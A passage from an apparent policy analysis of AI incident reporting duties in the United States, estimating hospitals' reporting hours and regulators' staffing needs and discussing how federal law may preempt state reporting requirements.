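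Duplicate reporting is a more practical worry. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, the hospital must already report some injuries to the tool's manufacturer and the FDA. It may also have to tell a state health agency. Reporting to a separate AI office would add another form about the same patient.

Gailmard and colleagues would instead send reports through existing channels where possible. A medical device failure would go to the FDA, and an aviation failure to the aviation reporting system. For this to work, the FDA would have to add a required question about AI to its form.

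AI incident reporting could also follow the example of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single place to report many kinds of emergency. It forwards reports of chemical spills to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A hospital could file one report on the triage tool. The health regulator would investigate the injury, and a central office could check whether the same underlying model had failed at an insurer or an employer. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend sharing reports with the agencies that have authority and expertise in each field.

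### The cost in hours

The Commerce Department's proposed frontier AI reports would have taken 5,000 hours a year in total, according to an estimate in the Federal Register. With at most 15 companies reporting, that averages at least 333 hours each. No comparable estimate exists for hospitals, so the following figures are based on assumptions.

Assuming the United States has 6,000 hospitals and each would spend 40 hours a year on AI incident reports, the total would be 240,000 hours. That is 48 times the Commerce estimate, although each hospital would spend only about an eighth as long as each company in that estimate.

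The total falls quickly as the duty narrows. Assume that 10 of the 40 hours go on training staff and maintaining procedures, and the other 30 on 100 reports. Assume also that AI errors have roughly the same mix of severity as the incidents in the hospital study, so that 18 of the 100 cause harm and one of those is serious. The report on serious harm takes two hours, and each of the others takes about 17 minutes. Each row of the table keeps the limits in the rows above it.

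| Limit on the duty | Hospitals | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 40 | 240,000 |
| Only hospitals that use AI (81 percent) | 4,860 | 40 | 194,400 |
| Only errors that cause harm | 4,860 | 16.8 | 81,600 |
| Only serious harm | 4,860 | 12 | 58,300 |
| Smallest 1,860 hospitals exempt | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 |
| Reports go through an existing safety system | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

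The 81 percent comes from the national hospital survey by Richwine and colleagues. The last row assumes that hospitals would need only two hours a year for training and procedures if they added AI to a system they already use.

Limiting the duty to serious harm removes most of the work. Of the 12 hours that remain, 10 do not depend on the number of reports, so a legislature would save more time by using existing systems than by narrowing the definition again. Exempting small hospitals also saves time, but they may be the least able to test software themselves. Voluntary reports could recover some of the lost information.

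Assessing AI before use would take much more time. Hospitals with AI had adopted an average of nine of the uses in the survey. If each assessment took 40 hours and hospitals repeated it every year, 4,860 hospitals would spend about 1.75 million hours a year. Each would spend 360 hours, slightly more than each company would have spent under the Commerce proposal if it had covered all 15 companies. If suppliers assessed each product once and hospitals spent four hours checking it on their own patients, the hospitals' share would drop to about 175,000 hours.

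It is harder to calculate whether the benefit justifies these costs. At an assumed $100 an hour, the widest incident reporting duty in the table would cost hospitals $24 million a year, or $4,000 each. American agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they evaluate a rule, so the benefit would exceed the cost if the duty prevented two or three deaths a year nationwide. The time hospitals would spend on incident reports is therefore a weak objection to them, but this doesn't prove that the reports would prevent any deaths. The benefit is even harder to price for lenders and employers, because the harm is often a lost home or job.

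### Agencies that cannot keep up

Regulators also need enough staff to read the reports. If 4,860 hospitals each sent 100 a year and an official spent 15 minutes on each, the FTC would need about 68 full-time staff for hospital reports alone. Wyden's bill would give it at least 50 technology staff and up to 25 more for enforcement across every sector. If hospitals had to report only serious harm, three people could spend an hour on each report.

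Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that review can be expensive. They cite a federal programme of mandatory cyberattack reporting that is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think its benefits probably exceed its costs.

Agencies that oversee AI start with little money. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the $10 million that the federal AI Safety Institute received for 2024 with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. They favour incident reports partly because an agency that waits for reports needs fewer staff than one that licenses or inspects every system. Stanford HAI adds that governments could start with a small reporting system and expand it.

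Outside researchers could do some of the analysis. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academics investigated reports of harm from drugs and found dangerous reactions that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed. Their work led the FDA to issue warnings and change drug labels. Researchers need access to the data to do this, so a confidential system like the one American bank examiners use would rule out much of their help.

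Researchers cannot order a supplier to fix its software. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that a duty enforced mainly through complaints can fail, and an underfunded AI office could repeat that failure on a larger scale.

### Federal law and state duties

American states may not be free to fill the gap, because a valid federal law can override, or preempt, a state law. Gailmard and colleagues note that the large federal budget bill of 2025 originally contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Congress removed it before passing the bill. A broad moratorium could have blocked new duties on hospitals, insurers and employers as well as on frontier developers.

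The draft Great American AI Act is narrower and targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A state law requiring hospitals to report injuries might survive because it concerns the use of AI. A law requiring the triage tool's supplier to report how it trained the software would be at greater risk. States that want their reporting laws to last therefore have a reason to put the duty on the organisation that uses the system.

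Older federal laws that are not about AI can also override a state's reporting duty. Vermont required health insurers and similar bodies to send data on medical claims to a state database. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the federal law on employee benefits overrode this requirement for health plans that employers fund themselves. If a state required these plans to report claims that AI had wrongly refused, the plans could make the same argument.

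Wyden's bill would leave all state and local laws in place. States such as Colorado could keep stricter rules, but a company operating nationwide might have to send a yearly summary to the FTC and different reports to many states. Companies often accept a federal duty in return for a single national standard, but the bill does not offer one. Congress could reduce the duplication without overriding the states by adopting a common form, such as the one Perset and colleagues propose, and letting each state decide which events an organisation must report with it.
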